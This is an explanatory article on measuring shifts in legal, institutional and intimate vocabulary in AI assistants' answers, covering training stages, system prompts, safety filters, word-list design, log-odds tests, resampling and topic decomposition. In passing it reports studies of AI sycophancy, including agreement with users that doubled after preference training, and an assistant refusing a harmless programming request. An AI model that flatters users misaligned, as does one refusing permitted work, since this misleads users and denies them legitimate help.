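# Legal, institutional and intimate vocabulary in AI assistants' answers, and how safety filters and personas shape it

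## The three vocabularies and what can change them

The wording of answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini changes from one version to the next. Part of that wording is register, which *Imperative Interference* (2026) defines as the variety of language that people use in a particular social setting. Law, administration and close relationships each have a register, with words that are less common elsewhere. It is unclear whether those words have become more common in assistants' answers. No known study shows all three groups rising together, and medical disclaimers, which researchers have followed closely, became much rarer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

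Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a deposit that the landlord has not returned. A reply in a legal register might be: "Review the deposit clause in your contract, send the landlord a written demand and retain a copy as evidence." An institutional reply might be: "Please consult the guidelines in your tenancy documents, submit a written request through the appropriate channels and keep a copy for your records." An affectionate reply might be: "Oh no, sweetheart, what a pain. Look at what you signed, drop your landlord a note and keep a copy. I'm here if you need me." The advice is the same each time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal assistants remember a user's preferences, makes the same distinction between register, which may vary, and the substance of the answer, which stays fixed.

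Real assistants differ in this way too. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* reports a linguist's comparison of hundreds of short texts of similar length about diabetes, written by ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini wrote "high blood sugar" 158 times and ChatGPT 25 times. ChatGPT frequently used the more clinical "blood glucose levels", which Gemini used only once.

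### The word lists

The examples below illustrate each vocabulary. Anyone who wanted to count with them would have to test the lists first.

| Vocabulary | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Words of law and liability | liability, compliance, licensed attorney, contract, clause, breach, statute, jurisdiction, damages, evidence |
| Institutional | Words in which organisations state rules and procedures | policy, guidelines, appropriate channels, procedure, eligibility, escalate, authorised, submit a request, for your records, in accordance with |
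| Intimate: sexual | Words for sex and desire | sexual, erotic, arousal, naked |
| Intimate: affectionate | Endearments and expressions of closeness | sweetheart, darling, dear, hug |
| Intimate: therapeutic | Words of counselling and emotional care | trauma, healing, coping, "your feelings are valid" |

The intimate vocabulary needs three separate counts because one group of its words can become more common while another becomes rarer. If a developer forbade erotic writing and trained for warmth in the same release, a single total might stay the same even though both groups had changed.

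Several words belong to two lists. "Consent" is used in contract law and in sex education, and "compliance" in statutes and in staff handbooks. "Support" can mean a help desk or comfort, and "boundaries" can mean property lines or personal limits. A rise in "consent" therefore does not show by itself which vocabulary rose. A high count also does not prove a habit, since a legal word is often the right word. Wu and colleagues reserve the term "verbal tic" for recurrent expressions only weakly tied to what the situation calls for, so "contract" in an answer about a lease would not qualify.

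### From training text to screen

Developers build an assistant in stages and then add layers around it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists pretraining, two extensions of it, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Each stage can make a word more or less frequent.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Adding contracts or romance fiction to that text could make the model use more legal or intimate words, and removing them could make it use fewer. But formal text may lead to fewer words of obligation, not more. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compared expressions of obligation in stories that Reddit users and GPT-4o wrote from the same prompts. The Reddit users used 25.7 per 10,000 words and GPT-4o used 7.6, which is within the range of formal books published in the past century. *The Deontic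 Gap* attributes the difference to the formal written norms of the training text, but GPT-4o had also gone through later training, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the text.

In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers train the model to imitate example answers. If many examples end with advice to see a licensed attorney, the model should use that phrase more often, and editing it out of the examples should make it less frequent. The examples also contain unintended patterns. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, examined the public training data of Tülu 3, an open assistant. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset, and the finished model sometimes wrote code in reply to requests that merely used elaborate language. Even a small set of examples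 can affect a model's answers. Only 220 of some 940,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 which organisation had made it, and the model then sometimes credited that organisation with other companies' models.

Preference training makes a model's answers more like those rated higher by people, or by a reward model standing in for them. If raters slightly prefer answers that sound careful or comforting, the model uses more careful and comforting words, and it uses fewer official phrases if they mark down stiff prose. These preferences can be very slight. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave participants pairs of research summaries that differed mainly in how many words typical of a trained model they contained. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

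*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fine-tuned model's answers with the model's first choice before fine-tuning. The two matched for 77.7% of tokens. The largest changes were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and in safety disclaimers. Legal and institutional caution is similar to this wording, so later training is a natural place to look for changes in it. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained for mathematics and reasoning and found that supervised fine-tuning changed word choices much more than reinforcement learning did.

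Once the model is in use, each conversation is preceded by a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or a business that uses the model. The prompt can give the assistant a persona, meaning a character and manner, or just describe a setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the setting alone changed the register, with formal features such as Latinate words most common in a school context and least common in a video-blog context. A prompt can also forbid words. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, a persona prompt banned nine expressions, which then occurred in about 1% of utterances, compared with 17.4% where the ban did not apply. Related sensory words that the prompt did not name stayed at about twice the human participants' rate.

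The user's own message also strongly influences the words in the answer. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that when a message contained a given common noun, ChatGPT's reply was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain it too. For users replying to ChatGPT, the increase was 14 points. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) also found strong imitation in sixteen open models, though generally less after instruction tuning. A tenant who writes "breach" is therefore more likely to see "breach" in the answer.

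Last, a safety filter, a program separate from the model, may check the request or the answer and block or replace it. Replacing an explicit answer with a stock notice about "policy" would lower the count of sexual words and raise the count of institutional ones, with no change in the model. Refusals can also come from the model's own training. Murray and colleagues show Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing a harmless programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher". A user who sees only the screen may not know whether the filter or the model refused.

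### Designed shifts, emergent shifts and artefacts

A designed shift is a change in wording that a developer asked for in a rule, an instruction or a training target. The nine banned expressions are a clear example. An emergent shift is one that nobody asked for and that arose from training or from interactions between parts of the system. It is a side effect if it arose because the developer was pursuing another goal.

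*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes such a change in a model trained on moral dilemmas under assigned ethical frameworks, with rewards that the model itself supplied. The answers moved from exploratory analysis towards flat verdicts, and the stylistic features that the reward favoured tended to increase (a correlation of 0.61). But Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words, even when the prompt assigned a Kantian framework.

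Other emergent shifts have no such goal behind them and result from accidents in the data, like the link between "elucidate" and program code. Emergent shifts can still be explained. Murray and colleagues write that many surprising behaviours are "not mysterious emergent phenomena" and reflect structure that developers unintentionally included. Some shifts can even be predicted. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used preference data to forecast how a model's answers would change, including their refusal boilerplate, and the forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes.

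A fourth possibility is that the shift is an artefact of measurement. The assistant would word the same answer to the same question as before, and the apparent change comes from how someone collected or counted the answers. Longer answers give any word more chances to appear, as Wu and colleagues point out. A new mix of topics among users can also produce an apparent shift, as can the requested format. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), one model asked to name a colour never said "cerulean" in chat and always said it when the answer had to be in JSON, a machine-readable format. Researchers can also introduce the words through their own prompts. *Where the Evidence Lives* describes strikingly uniform phrasing that was first taken for a habit of the model, then found to reproduce two example phrases in the study's prompt.

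TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reports that the assistant was swearing more, an observation that fits any of these explanations.

A shift in vocabulary may also have several causes at once. Suppose the prevalence of legal vocabulary, meaning the share of answers with at least one word from the list, rises from 10% to 16%. A new rule on recommending lawyers might account for three of the six percentage points, raters' taste for cautious answers for two, and longer answers for one. Whether the shift was designed would then have no single answer, because the rule's effect was designed, the raters' effect was not, and the last point came from length without any change of wording. Real causes may not add up this neatly, since an instruction can amplify a tendency from training.

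The answer also depends on exactly what the developer requested. In its instructions for recognising a casual tone, *Why Bother Me Again?* lists affectionate forms of address as one marker. If a developer trained a model towards that description, a rise in "sweetheart" would be intended. The same rise would be a side effect if the developer had asked only for friendliness.

### What each cause predicts

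Causes that look alike in a total can still differ in where the words appear, when they start and what removes them.

| Candidate cause | Where the words should appear | When they should start | What should make them disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | In the untuned model, and in other developers' models trained on similar text | With a new base model | Different pretraining text, or later training that counteracts it |
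| Fine-tuning examples | In answers to requests that resemble the examples in topic or phrasing | At the fine-tuning stage | Retraining without those examples, or with others that balance them |
| Preference training | Across many topics in one developer's models | At the preference stage | Retraining with different ratings or a different reward |
| Content policy taught in training | In the topics that the rule covers | With the first version trained under the rule | Retraining under a changed rule |
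| System prompt or persona | In the products and personas that carry the instruction | When the instruction changes, even with the same model | Deleting the instruction |
| Safety filter | In blocked or replaced answers, often in identical wording | When the operator installs or adjusts the filter | Switching the filter off |
| Users' wording or topics | In replies to messages that already contain the words or raise the subject | When the mix of users or questions changes | Asking a fixed set of questions |
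| Artefact of counting | Under one format, answer length or counting method | When the method changes | Repeating the count with format, length and method held constant |

Place is often the easiest of these to check from outside. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) uses it to study the em dash, which many readers associate with AI prose. Rates of use differ greatly between developers, and Llama models produced no em dashes at all. If shared training text were the whole cause, models trained on similar text should use the dash about equally, so *The Last Fingerprint* concludes that pretraining supplies the tendency and later training sets its strength. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a rise in the word "goblin", which clustered in one persona.

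It is harder to tell when a change happened. A commercial release usually delivers the results of fine-tuning and preference training together, so outsiders see one date for both. A model's name is not a reliable guide either. Wu and colleagues record that Xiaomi replaced the model behind an unchanged service name on 25 September 2026. Some open models can be examined more closely. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models, from the OLMo and Apertus families, whose developers published a copy after each stage of later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used such copies to trace a change in OLMo 3 to preference training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after that stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. Word counts on the same copies would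 locate a change in vocabulary in the same way.

The strongest evidence for a suspected cause comes from removing it. Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of the examples that had taught Tülu 3 to reject true statements about inventions, and the false rejections declined. Banning a word in the system prompt doesn't show where the word came from, because a ban can suppress it whether the source was pretraining, raters or a persona.

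## Counting the words

An investigator has to establish that an assistant's wording changed before looking for the cause. The result of a word count depends on which words are on the list, the unit of measurement, and how many separate questions led to their use.

### Building and checking a word list

Candidate words can come from texts typical of each vocabulary: contracts and court forms for legal words, staff handbooks for institutional ones, and counselling guides for therapeutic ones. Researchers must also decide what counts as one word. If "liable", "liability" and "liabilities" are separate entries, a rise spread across all three may be too small to notice in any of them. The problem is greater in languages with many verb endings. To avoid this problem, Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, merged the forms of each Korean verb into one entry.

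Many candidates also have meanings that have nothing to do with the vocabulary.

| Word | Meaning to count | Other meanings | Safer entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| court | A court of law | A tennis court; to court investors | "small claims court", "court order" |
| party | A side in a contract or lawsuit | A birthday party; a political party | "party to the contract" |
| intimate | Sexual or emotionally close | An intimate knowledge of Rome; to intimate that someone should leave | "intimate relationship" |

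Longer phrases are less likely to be miscounted than single words, but it still happens. "Third party" looks legal, yet in answers about software it usually refers to another company's app. The investigator can find such cases only by reading the answers. For each word or phrase, the investigator draws perhaps 100 uses at random from each version's answers, hides which version they came from, and asks two people to mark the uses that have the intended meaning. If only a third of the uses of "party" have the legal meaning, the word should be dropped from the list or replaced with a phrase.

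The readers need to check both versions because a word's mix of meanings can change between them. If "party" occurs 200 times per million words in both, but the legal share rises from 30% to 45%, legal uses rise from 60 to 90 per million. The readers should also check some answers that contain none of the listed words, since these may include legal language that the list missed, such as "sue".

Sometimes an expression's position shows its meaning. In *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted "Absolutely!" as a flattering opener only at the start of an answer. When an expression fitted two categories, their program assigned it to the likelier one to avoid counting it twice. "Consent" and "compliance" need a similar rule because each belongs to two vocabularies.

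A word can have the meaning being counted and still be the right word for the question. In a later review, Wu and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the share of all answers in which a reader judges the expression unnecessary or inappropriate. If the prevalence of legal vocabulary rose from 10% to 16% while this second figure stayed at 4%, the questions would have called for most of the additional legal words. Wu and colleagues advise giving readers examples of both appropriate use and errors, and reporting how often the readers disagree.

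Software can also choose the words, by comparing two bodies of text and listing the words whose frequency rose most. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tried this on answers that people had posted to a network of question-and-answer sites, with the sites split into two halves. The list from one half began with "configuration", "overall", "skills" and "children", and the first 20 words from the other included "oxygen" and "egypt". The method had mostly found subjects that people were discussing more. Liu attributes the method's success on biomedical abstracts to that collection's enormous size and slowly changing topics. The method should also work better on an assistant if each version answers the same questions, because the subjects then stay fixed.

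*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) proposes two measures that don't require a hand-picked word list. Its Lexical Alignment Score identifies overused words, and its Triangulated Preference Shift estimates how much of the overuse comes from preference training. However the candidate words are chosen, the final count should use new answers, because a word chosen for its rise in one sample may have risen there by chance.

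### Rates and prevalence

The rate per million words is the number of uses of listed words divided by the total number of words, times a million. Prevalence is the share of answers with at least one listed word. The rate can rise while prevalence falls.

The rate per million words misleads when a few answers repeat a word many times, as a draft contract may do with "liability", or when answers become longer or shorter. If an assistant ends every answer with advice to see a licensed attorney, and its average answer grows from 200 to 400 words, the rate of "licensed attorney" falls from 5,000 to 2,500 per million, although every user still gets the advice.

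Prevalence doesn't count repetition, so it stays the same if answers go from one legal word each to ten. It also increases with answer length. If listed words make up 2,000 of every million words and occur at random, about 33% of 200-word answers will contain at least one, compared with about 55% of 400-word answers. Models differ enough in answer length for this to matter. In the test that Wu and colleagues reported in April 2026, answers averaged 412 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 623 for Claude Opus 4.7.

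Liu counted the number of different list words per hundred words of prose, a measure that lies between the two. Repeating "ensure" does not raise this rate, and a longer answer does not automatically raise it. Liu also treated answers of fewer than 20 words as if they had 20, since one list word in a five-word reply would otherwise give a very high rate of 20 per hundred.

Some text should be removed before counting. Liu removed program code and web addresses. In an assistant's answers, passages copied from a contract the user pasted in are another obvious candidate for removal. Headings also need checking because they can distort the count. Lee found that changes in the mix of journals and in the headings of structured abstracts had produced apparent 30-fold rises in a year before ChatGPT existed. A new stock heading such as "Policy note" could similarly make institutional vocabulary appear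 to rise.

It is best to report the rate, the prevalence and the average length together. If the rate rises but the prevalence barely changes, a few answers probably contain most of the new uses.

### Testing the difference for one word

The odds of a word are its uses divided by all the other words in the sample. The log-odds ratio compares the odds in two samples. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, in *Fightin' Words* (2008), developed a form of it for finding the words that distinguish political parties. Their method adds a number of imaginary uses, called a prior, to each real count:

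δ = ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)] − ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)]

σ ≈ √[1/(y₂ + α) + 1/(y₁ + α)]

z = δ / σ

The symbols have these meanings:

- y₁ and y₂ are the uses of the word in the old and new versions' answers.
- n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in those answers.
- α is the number of imaginary uses of this word, usually set in proportion to its frequency in some larger body of text.
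- α₀ is the total of the imaginary uses for all words.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- δ is the log-odds ratio, which is positive if the word became more common.
- σ is the standard error of δ, a measure of how far chance could move it.
- z is the number of standard errors between δ and zero.

The imaginary counts for the whole vocabulary define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how frequent each word might be before anyone looks at the samples.

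Suppose "liability" appears 120 times in a million words from the old version and 180 times in a million from the new one. Without the prior, δ is very nearly ln(180/120), or 0.405, because the numbers of other words are almost equal. The standard error is √(1/180 + 1/120), or 0.118, so z is about 3.4. If each use were independent of the others, chance alone would produce a z at least this far from zero about 6 times in 10,000.

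The prior changes this result only a little. With 100,000 imaginary words, of which 15 are "liability", δ becomes 0.368 and z about 3.3. The prior affects rare words much more. If a word appears three times in the new sample and never in the old one, its log-odds ratio without a prior is infinite. Adding one imaginary use to each count lowers the ratio to about 1.39, with a standard error of 1.12 and a z of only 1.2. Without the prior, words that occurred only a few times would fill the top of any ranking.

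A z of 3.4 is also weaker evidence if the investigator tested many words. Among 150 words that had not changed at all, we would expect seven or eight to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 150 words, it raises the required z to about 3.6, so the result for "liability" is no longer significant.

### When three prompts supply the extra uses

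The standard error of 0.118 treats every use as a separate piece of evidence, but an answer that contains "liability" once is likely to contain it again. Imagine that the two versions answered the same 1,000 prompts, at about 1,000 words per answer. On 997 of the prompts, each version used "liability" 120 times in total. The other three prompts asked for a draft contract, and the new version used the word 20 times in each draft while the old version never used it. The totals are still 120 and 180, and z is still 3.4, but the whole increase comes from three drafts.

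Checking prevalence is a first way to spot when a few answers account for a rise in the rate. If the 120 shared uses fell in 120 different answers, prevalence rose only from 12.0% to 12.3%, while the rate rose by half.

Resampling by prompt, a form of bootstrapping, shows how much the result depends on those drafts. A program draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts come up several times and others not at all. It keeps both versions' answers to a prompt together, recalculates the log ratio, and repeats this thousands of times.

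In about 5% of these artificial samples, none of the three contract prompts appears and the rise is zero. In a few, the contract prompts appear seven times or more and the rate more than doubles. The middle 95% of the results runs from 0 to about 0.77, or from no change to slightly more than double. The standard error is now about 0.2 and z is about 2. The three drafts support a claim about contract drafting, but not about the assistant's general vocabulary.

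If 60 prompts had each supplied one extra use, the totals would be identical, but resampling would give a range of about 0.3 to 0.5, clearly above zero. In real data the two versions would also differ somewhat on the remaining prompts, so both ranges would be wider.

Wu and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks, not individual sentences, when two systems answer the same tasks. For tests with several turns, they recommend resampling whole conversations.

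### Comparing the list with ordinary words

An increase in how often a set of words appears may hold up under resampling and still be part of a wider change in the language. Control lists of ordinary words with similar frequency show how much a set's frequency can change for unrelated reasons.

Liu counted 56 words in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 Stack Exchange sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Earlier research had found that language models overuse these words, which include "delve", "crucial" and "ensure", and Liu fixed the list before reading any of the answers. Liu left out Stack Overflow, the largest site, because it would have dominated the totals. From the second quarter of 2023, the words appeared about 14% more often than expected from a trend line fitted to the period before ChatGPT.

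Liu then built 1,000 control lists. Each replaced every listed word with a random word from the same twentieth of the frequency range, so the replacements were about as common as the originals. Of these lists, 95% ended between 9% below and 7% above their own trends, and the highest rose about 7%. The words typical of language models rose about twice as much as the highest control list.

"Ensure" accounted for much of the rise, but without it the list was still 10% above trend and above every control list. "Delve" and "tapestry", two of the best-known signs of AI writing, did not rise.

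A general move towards formal writing could have made the same words more common. Liu tested this with 14 connectives, such as "however", and 20 formal words, such as "significant" and "appropriate". Both groups ended 3 to 6% below trend when every site counted equally. When sites with more answers counted for more, the connectives rose by up to 10%, so the distinction from general formality was less clear. Any rise in institutional vocabulary would need a similar check, since "appropriate channels" might become more common only because the prose had become more formal.

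The study measures answers that people posted, not assistant output, and Liu had no data on who used a model. The rise was about 29%, relative to matched controls, on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and zero on the third where they edited most. The overall 14% is an average across these communities and doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT itself produces the words.

The same method would work on an assistant's answers, but legal vocabulary complicates it. Liu matched control words only on frequency, so the words on each random list come from unrelated subjects, and their rises and falls largely cancel out. Because legal words share a subject, "contract", "clause" and "breach" will all become more frequent if more users ask about leases. The legal list could then rise more than any of the 1,000 random lists without any change in the assistant's habits. Lists of words from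 other single subjects, such as cooking, plumbing or medicine, would be fairer controls.

### Why a fixed list ages

A word list that suits one generation of models may not suit the next. Lee examined 398,296 Korean journal abstracts from 2018 to August 2026 and compared each word's frequency with its trend before 2023. Like the Stack Exchange posts, the abstracts are texts that people published, some written with a model's help. A verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with the 5.3% expected from the earlier trend. Plainer verbs, such as one meaning "look into", fell to about a quarter of their expected frequency.

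The words that were becoming more common changed between 2025 and 2026. In the English abstracts of the same articles, words typical of the 2024 models became less common in 2026. Lee also collected 1,437 abstracts generated by five models for comparison. A Korean model released in late 2024 used the words that had peaked in the journals that year, which fits the idea that the words change with each generation of models.

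Lee's minimum estimate of the share of Korean abstracts that a model had written or edited rose from 3.5% in 2024 to 10.5% in 2025 and 16.1% in 2026. An investigator who kept counting the 2024 words might have concluded instead that people were using models less. Lee's figures depend on several assumptions, including that the old trend would have continued without the models.

Publicity can also make a word list obsolete. Lee cites earlier research in which "delve" became less common after people began to discuss it as a sign of AI writing, while words that drew less attention kept becoming more common.

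Lee chose words in one half of the journals and measured them in the other half, so that words that had risen by luck would not inflate the result. This gave higher minimum estimates of 7.8%, 20.6% and 33.0% for the three years. For years before ChatGPT, when the true figure was zero, the same procedure gave at most 2.9 percentage points. Subject matter explains part of the remainder. When Lee kept only the words that three language models had all classified as style, the 2026 estimate fell from 33.0% to 14.7%.

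Legal words probably fall out of use more slowly than "delve", because answers about leases will still need to mention clauses. But if a new version of an assistant replaced "liability" with "legal exposure", a count using the old word list would wrongly show a fall in legal vocabulary. Keeping the old list for continuity and adding a new one, chosen using a separate set of answers, would reveal the substitution.

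### Testing the Verbal Tic Index

Wu and colleagues combined several counts into one score, the Verbal Tic Index. In their April 2026 report they describe sending 10,000 prompts, each in English and Chinese, to eight models and collecting 160,000 answers. The prompts covered ten kinds of task, from translation to emotional support. A program searched for more than 200 English and 150 Chinese expressions, including flattering openers, hedges, sympathetic phrases and overused words. It also looked for phrases that were unusually common compared with Wikipedia and Reddit. Separately, 120 people rated samples of the answers. The formula for the index is:

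VTI = 0.3T + 0.2(1 − D) + 0.3S + 0.2R

T is the prevalence of verbal tics, D is the variety of words, S is a sycophancy score based on flattering openers and sympathetic phrases, and R is how often phrases recur across answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 0.590, and DeepSeek V3.2 the lowest, 0.295.

The ranking depends little on the sycophancy score. If the sycophancy figures in the results table are the S of the formula, subtracting 0.3S from each total only swaps Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2. Length does not explain Gemini's top position either, since its answers were the shortest on average and so had the fewest opportunities for a tic.

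The index is less useful as evidence about what accompanies verbal tics, because the report compares it with sycophancy and lexical variety, which are both components of the index. Across the eight models, the published index and sycophancy figures correlate at 0.98, which is unsurprising when a phrase such as "I understand your concern" raises both T and S. Wu and colleagues also chose the weights to match human judgements as closely as possible on 500 annotated answers, so some agreement with human judgement is built in.

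The study's main statistical claim, which concerns only sycophancy, is that models with higher sycophancy scores sounded less natural to the raters. The reported correlation is −0.87, with a p-value below 0.001, but recalculating it from the published scores gives about −0.90. The same scores give a correlation of about −0.89 between sycophancy and trust, rather than the reported −0.78. The reported p-value is also too small, since a correlation of −0.87 across eight models has a p-value of about 0.005. The relationship is strong in any case, but the eight models differ in many other ways, so the correlation cannot show that sycophancy caused the lower ratings.

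Wu and colleagues report making all their requests between 1 and 15 March 2026 and include Claude Opus 4.7 among the models. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026), access to that model opened on 16 April. The report does not mention early access, so either the dates or the model's name may be wrong. Outsiders cannot check because the team released its prompts, word list and code but not the raw answers.

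Averaged across models, the tic rate was 0.55 for emotional support and 0.09 for translation. It also roughly doubled between the first and twentieth turns of a conversation. Sympathetic phrases are often appropriate in emotional support, but the index counts them whether or not they are warranted. The group's later review recommends reporting stock phrases, unwarranted uses, repetition and length separately, and comparing them with human writing of the same kind, since an encyclopedia article and a support conversation follow different norms.

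The April report's title refers to a rise in verbal tics, but its answers come from one two-week period and one version of each model, so it contains no evidence that the tics became more common. It attributes them to training that rewards agreeable answers, but it includes no tests of any model before and after that training.

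## Separating users' topics from the assistant's wording

If a larger share of users ask about law, an assistant will use legal vocabulary more often even if it answers each question as before. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by sending every model the same prompts, but word counts from real conversations reflect both what people asked and how the assistant replied.

### Dividing a rise into topics and wording

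Suppose legal chats grow from 5% to 8% of an assistant's traffic between two months. In both months, the assistant uses 9,000 legal words per million in legal chats and 200 per million in other chats, and its answers have the same average length in every chat.

| | Legal words per million | Share before | Share after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal chats | 9,000 | 5% | 8% | 450 | 720 |
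| Other chats | 200 | 95% | 92% | 190 | 184 |
| All chats | | 100% | 100% | 640 | 904 |

The overall rate rises by 41%, although anyone who asked the same question in both months would have noticed no difference.

Usually topics and wording both change. An investigator can then separate them with a method that demographers use to compare death rates in populations of different ages:

change in overall rate = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2 + Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

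For each topic, s is its share of all the words in the answers and r is its number of legal words per million words. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later periods, and Σ means the sum over all topics. The first sum is the effect of topics and the second is the effect of wording.

If the rate in legal chats also rose from 9,000 to 10,000, the overall rate would reach 984, an increase of 344. Topics would account for 279 of that and wording for 65. The formula averages the two periods because using only the earlier figures would give 264 for topics and 50 for wording, leaving out the 30 that comes from both changing at once.

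The result depends on how finely the investigator divides the topics. Suppose half the words in legal chats come from answers to quick questions, with 4,000 legal words per million, and the other half come from contract drafts, with 14,000. The average is 9,000. If drafts grow to 60% of the words, the average rises to 10,000 even though neither kind of answer has changed. An investigator who treats all legal chats as one topic could mistake this change in what people requested for a change in the assistant's wording. But if the topics are very narrow, each may contain too few answers for a reliable rate.

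Answer length also affects the overall rate. If only the legal answers became 50% longer, legal chats would supply 7.3% of all words instead of 5%, and the overall rate would rise from 640 to 844. The formula would count this as a topic effect, even though people were asking the same questions and legal answers used legal words at the same rate. It therefore helps to compare each topic's share of chats with its share of words. Prevalence has to be calculated from each topic's share of answers instead. If 90% of legal answers and 6% of others contained a listed word, the original change in topics would raise prevalence from 10.2% to 12.7%.

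The same arithmetic can estimate how much of an observed rise comes from a change in topics. In the original example, each percentage point of traffic that moves to legal chats adds 88 legal words per million. If the overall rate had risen by 264 words per million but legal chats had grown by only one point, according to usage data, the change in topics would explain a third of the rise.

### What people ask about

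Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance stayed at about 29%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages over the year. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but it relied on online posts, which Chatterji and colleagues consider unrepresentative.

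The 24 categories don't include law. A question about a lease could be counted as how-to advice, specific information or text editing, so these figures can't show whether legal questions became more common.

The study does separate two other possible causes of change, new users bringing different interests and existing users changing their habits. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues grouped people by when they signed up and found that the rise came mainly from changing use within each group. An investigator could analyze a rise in legal questions the same way.

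The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reports that insurance questions surged after US insurance subsidies expired. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* puts messages about health insurance, including claims and billing, at 1.6 to 1.9 million a week. Answers to these probably contain many institutional words, such as "eligibility". But people were already sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so only about one message in 10,000 is about health insurance. Even a large surge in these messages would hardly affect an overall count of institutional words, though it could dominate a count limited to insurance.

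Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, or 6%, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Health made up 27% of these conversations and relationships 12%, or about 1.6% and 0.7% of the full sample. Legal guidance was outside the top four subjects, the smallest of which made up 11%, so it must have been below 0.7% of the full sample. That figure excludes requests for general legal information and legal work such as drafting a client's contract.

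There is some evidence that users' topics change over time. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a rise in personal questions about sport, product comparisons and home maintenance. Anthropic reports that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Later editions are harder to compare because Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) changed the sampling and introduced a new classifier.

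These figures show no trend for legal questions, and for health and relationships they give only single values under different definitions. They also leave out many professional users. The public data in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* comes from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage, so it would miss a lawyer using a firm's account.

A correct topic label can still cover very different requests. Anthropic found that "counseling" conversations included people working on mental health skills and people drafting clinical documents. A therapist writing an assessment form needs institutional words, while a person in distress is more likely to receive therapeutic ones. If more therapists began using Claude, the vocabulary of counseling conversations would change, though their share of all conversations might not.

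### How strongly the question affects the words

*Words matter* (Kouns, 2026) directly measured the effect of the question. It put five questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and collected 30 answers to each question from each assistant, 600 in all. The questions covered how grief changes a person, rural healthcare, leaving a stable job, what it is like to be the assistant, and the liar's paradox ("This statement is false. Is it true or false?").

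A program counted words in the answers using a 1,897-word dictionary of intellectual, affective and action words. Affective words made up 7.0% of the dictionary words in answers about the paradox and 61.6% in answers about grief. Action words made up 60.3% in answers about rural healthcare, a far higher share than for any other question.

Kouns reports that question type accounted for about 94 to 95% of the variance in each category. These percentages are partial eta-squared values, calculated by dividing the variation due to the question by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The denominator excludes variation due to the assistant. For affective words, the values were 0.948 for the question and 0.177 for the assistant, which add up to more than 1 and so cannot be shares of one total. They do imply that the question produced about 85 times as much variation in affective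 words as the choice of assistant.

That ratio depends heavily on the choice of questions. Kouns selected five to cover the full range of the three categories, and grief and a logical paradox call for very different words whoever answers. With five questions about leases, the assistant would probably have accounted for a much larger share. The result for grief, however, did not depend on one phrasing. In a further test with four differently worded questions about loss, affective words made up 53.4% to 64.3% of the dictionary words when the prompt gave no instruction about tone.

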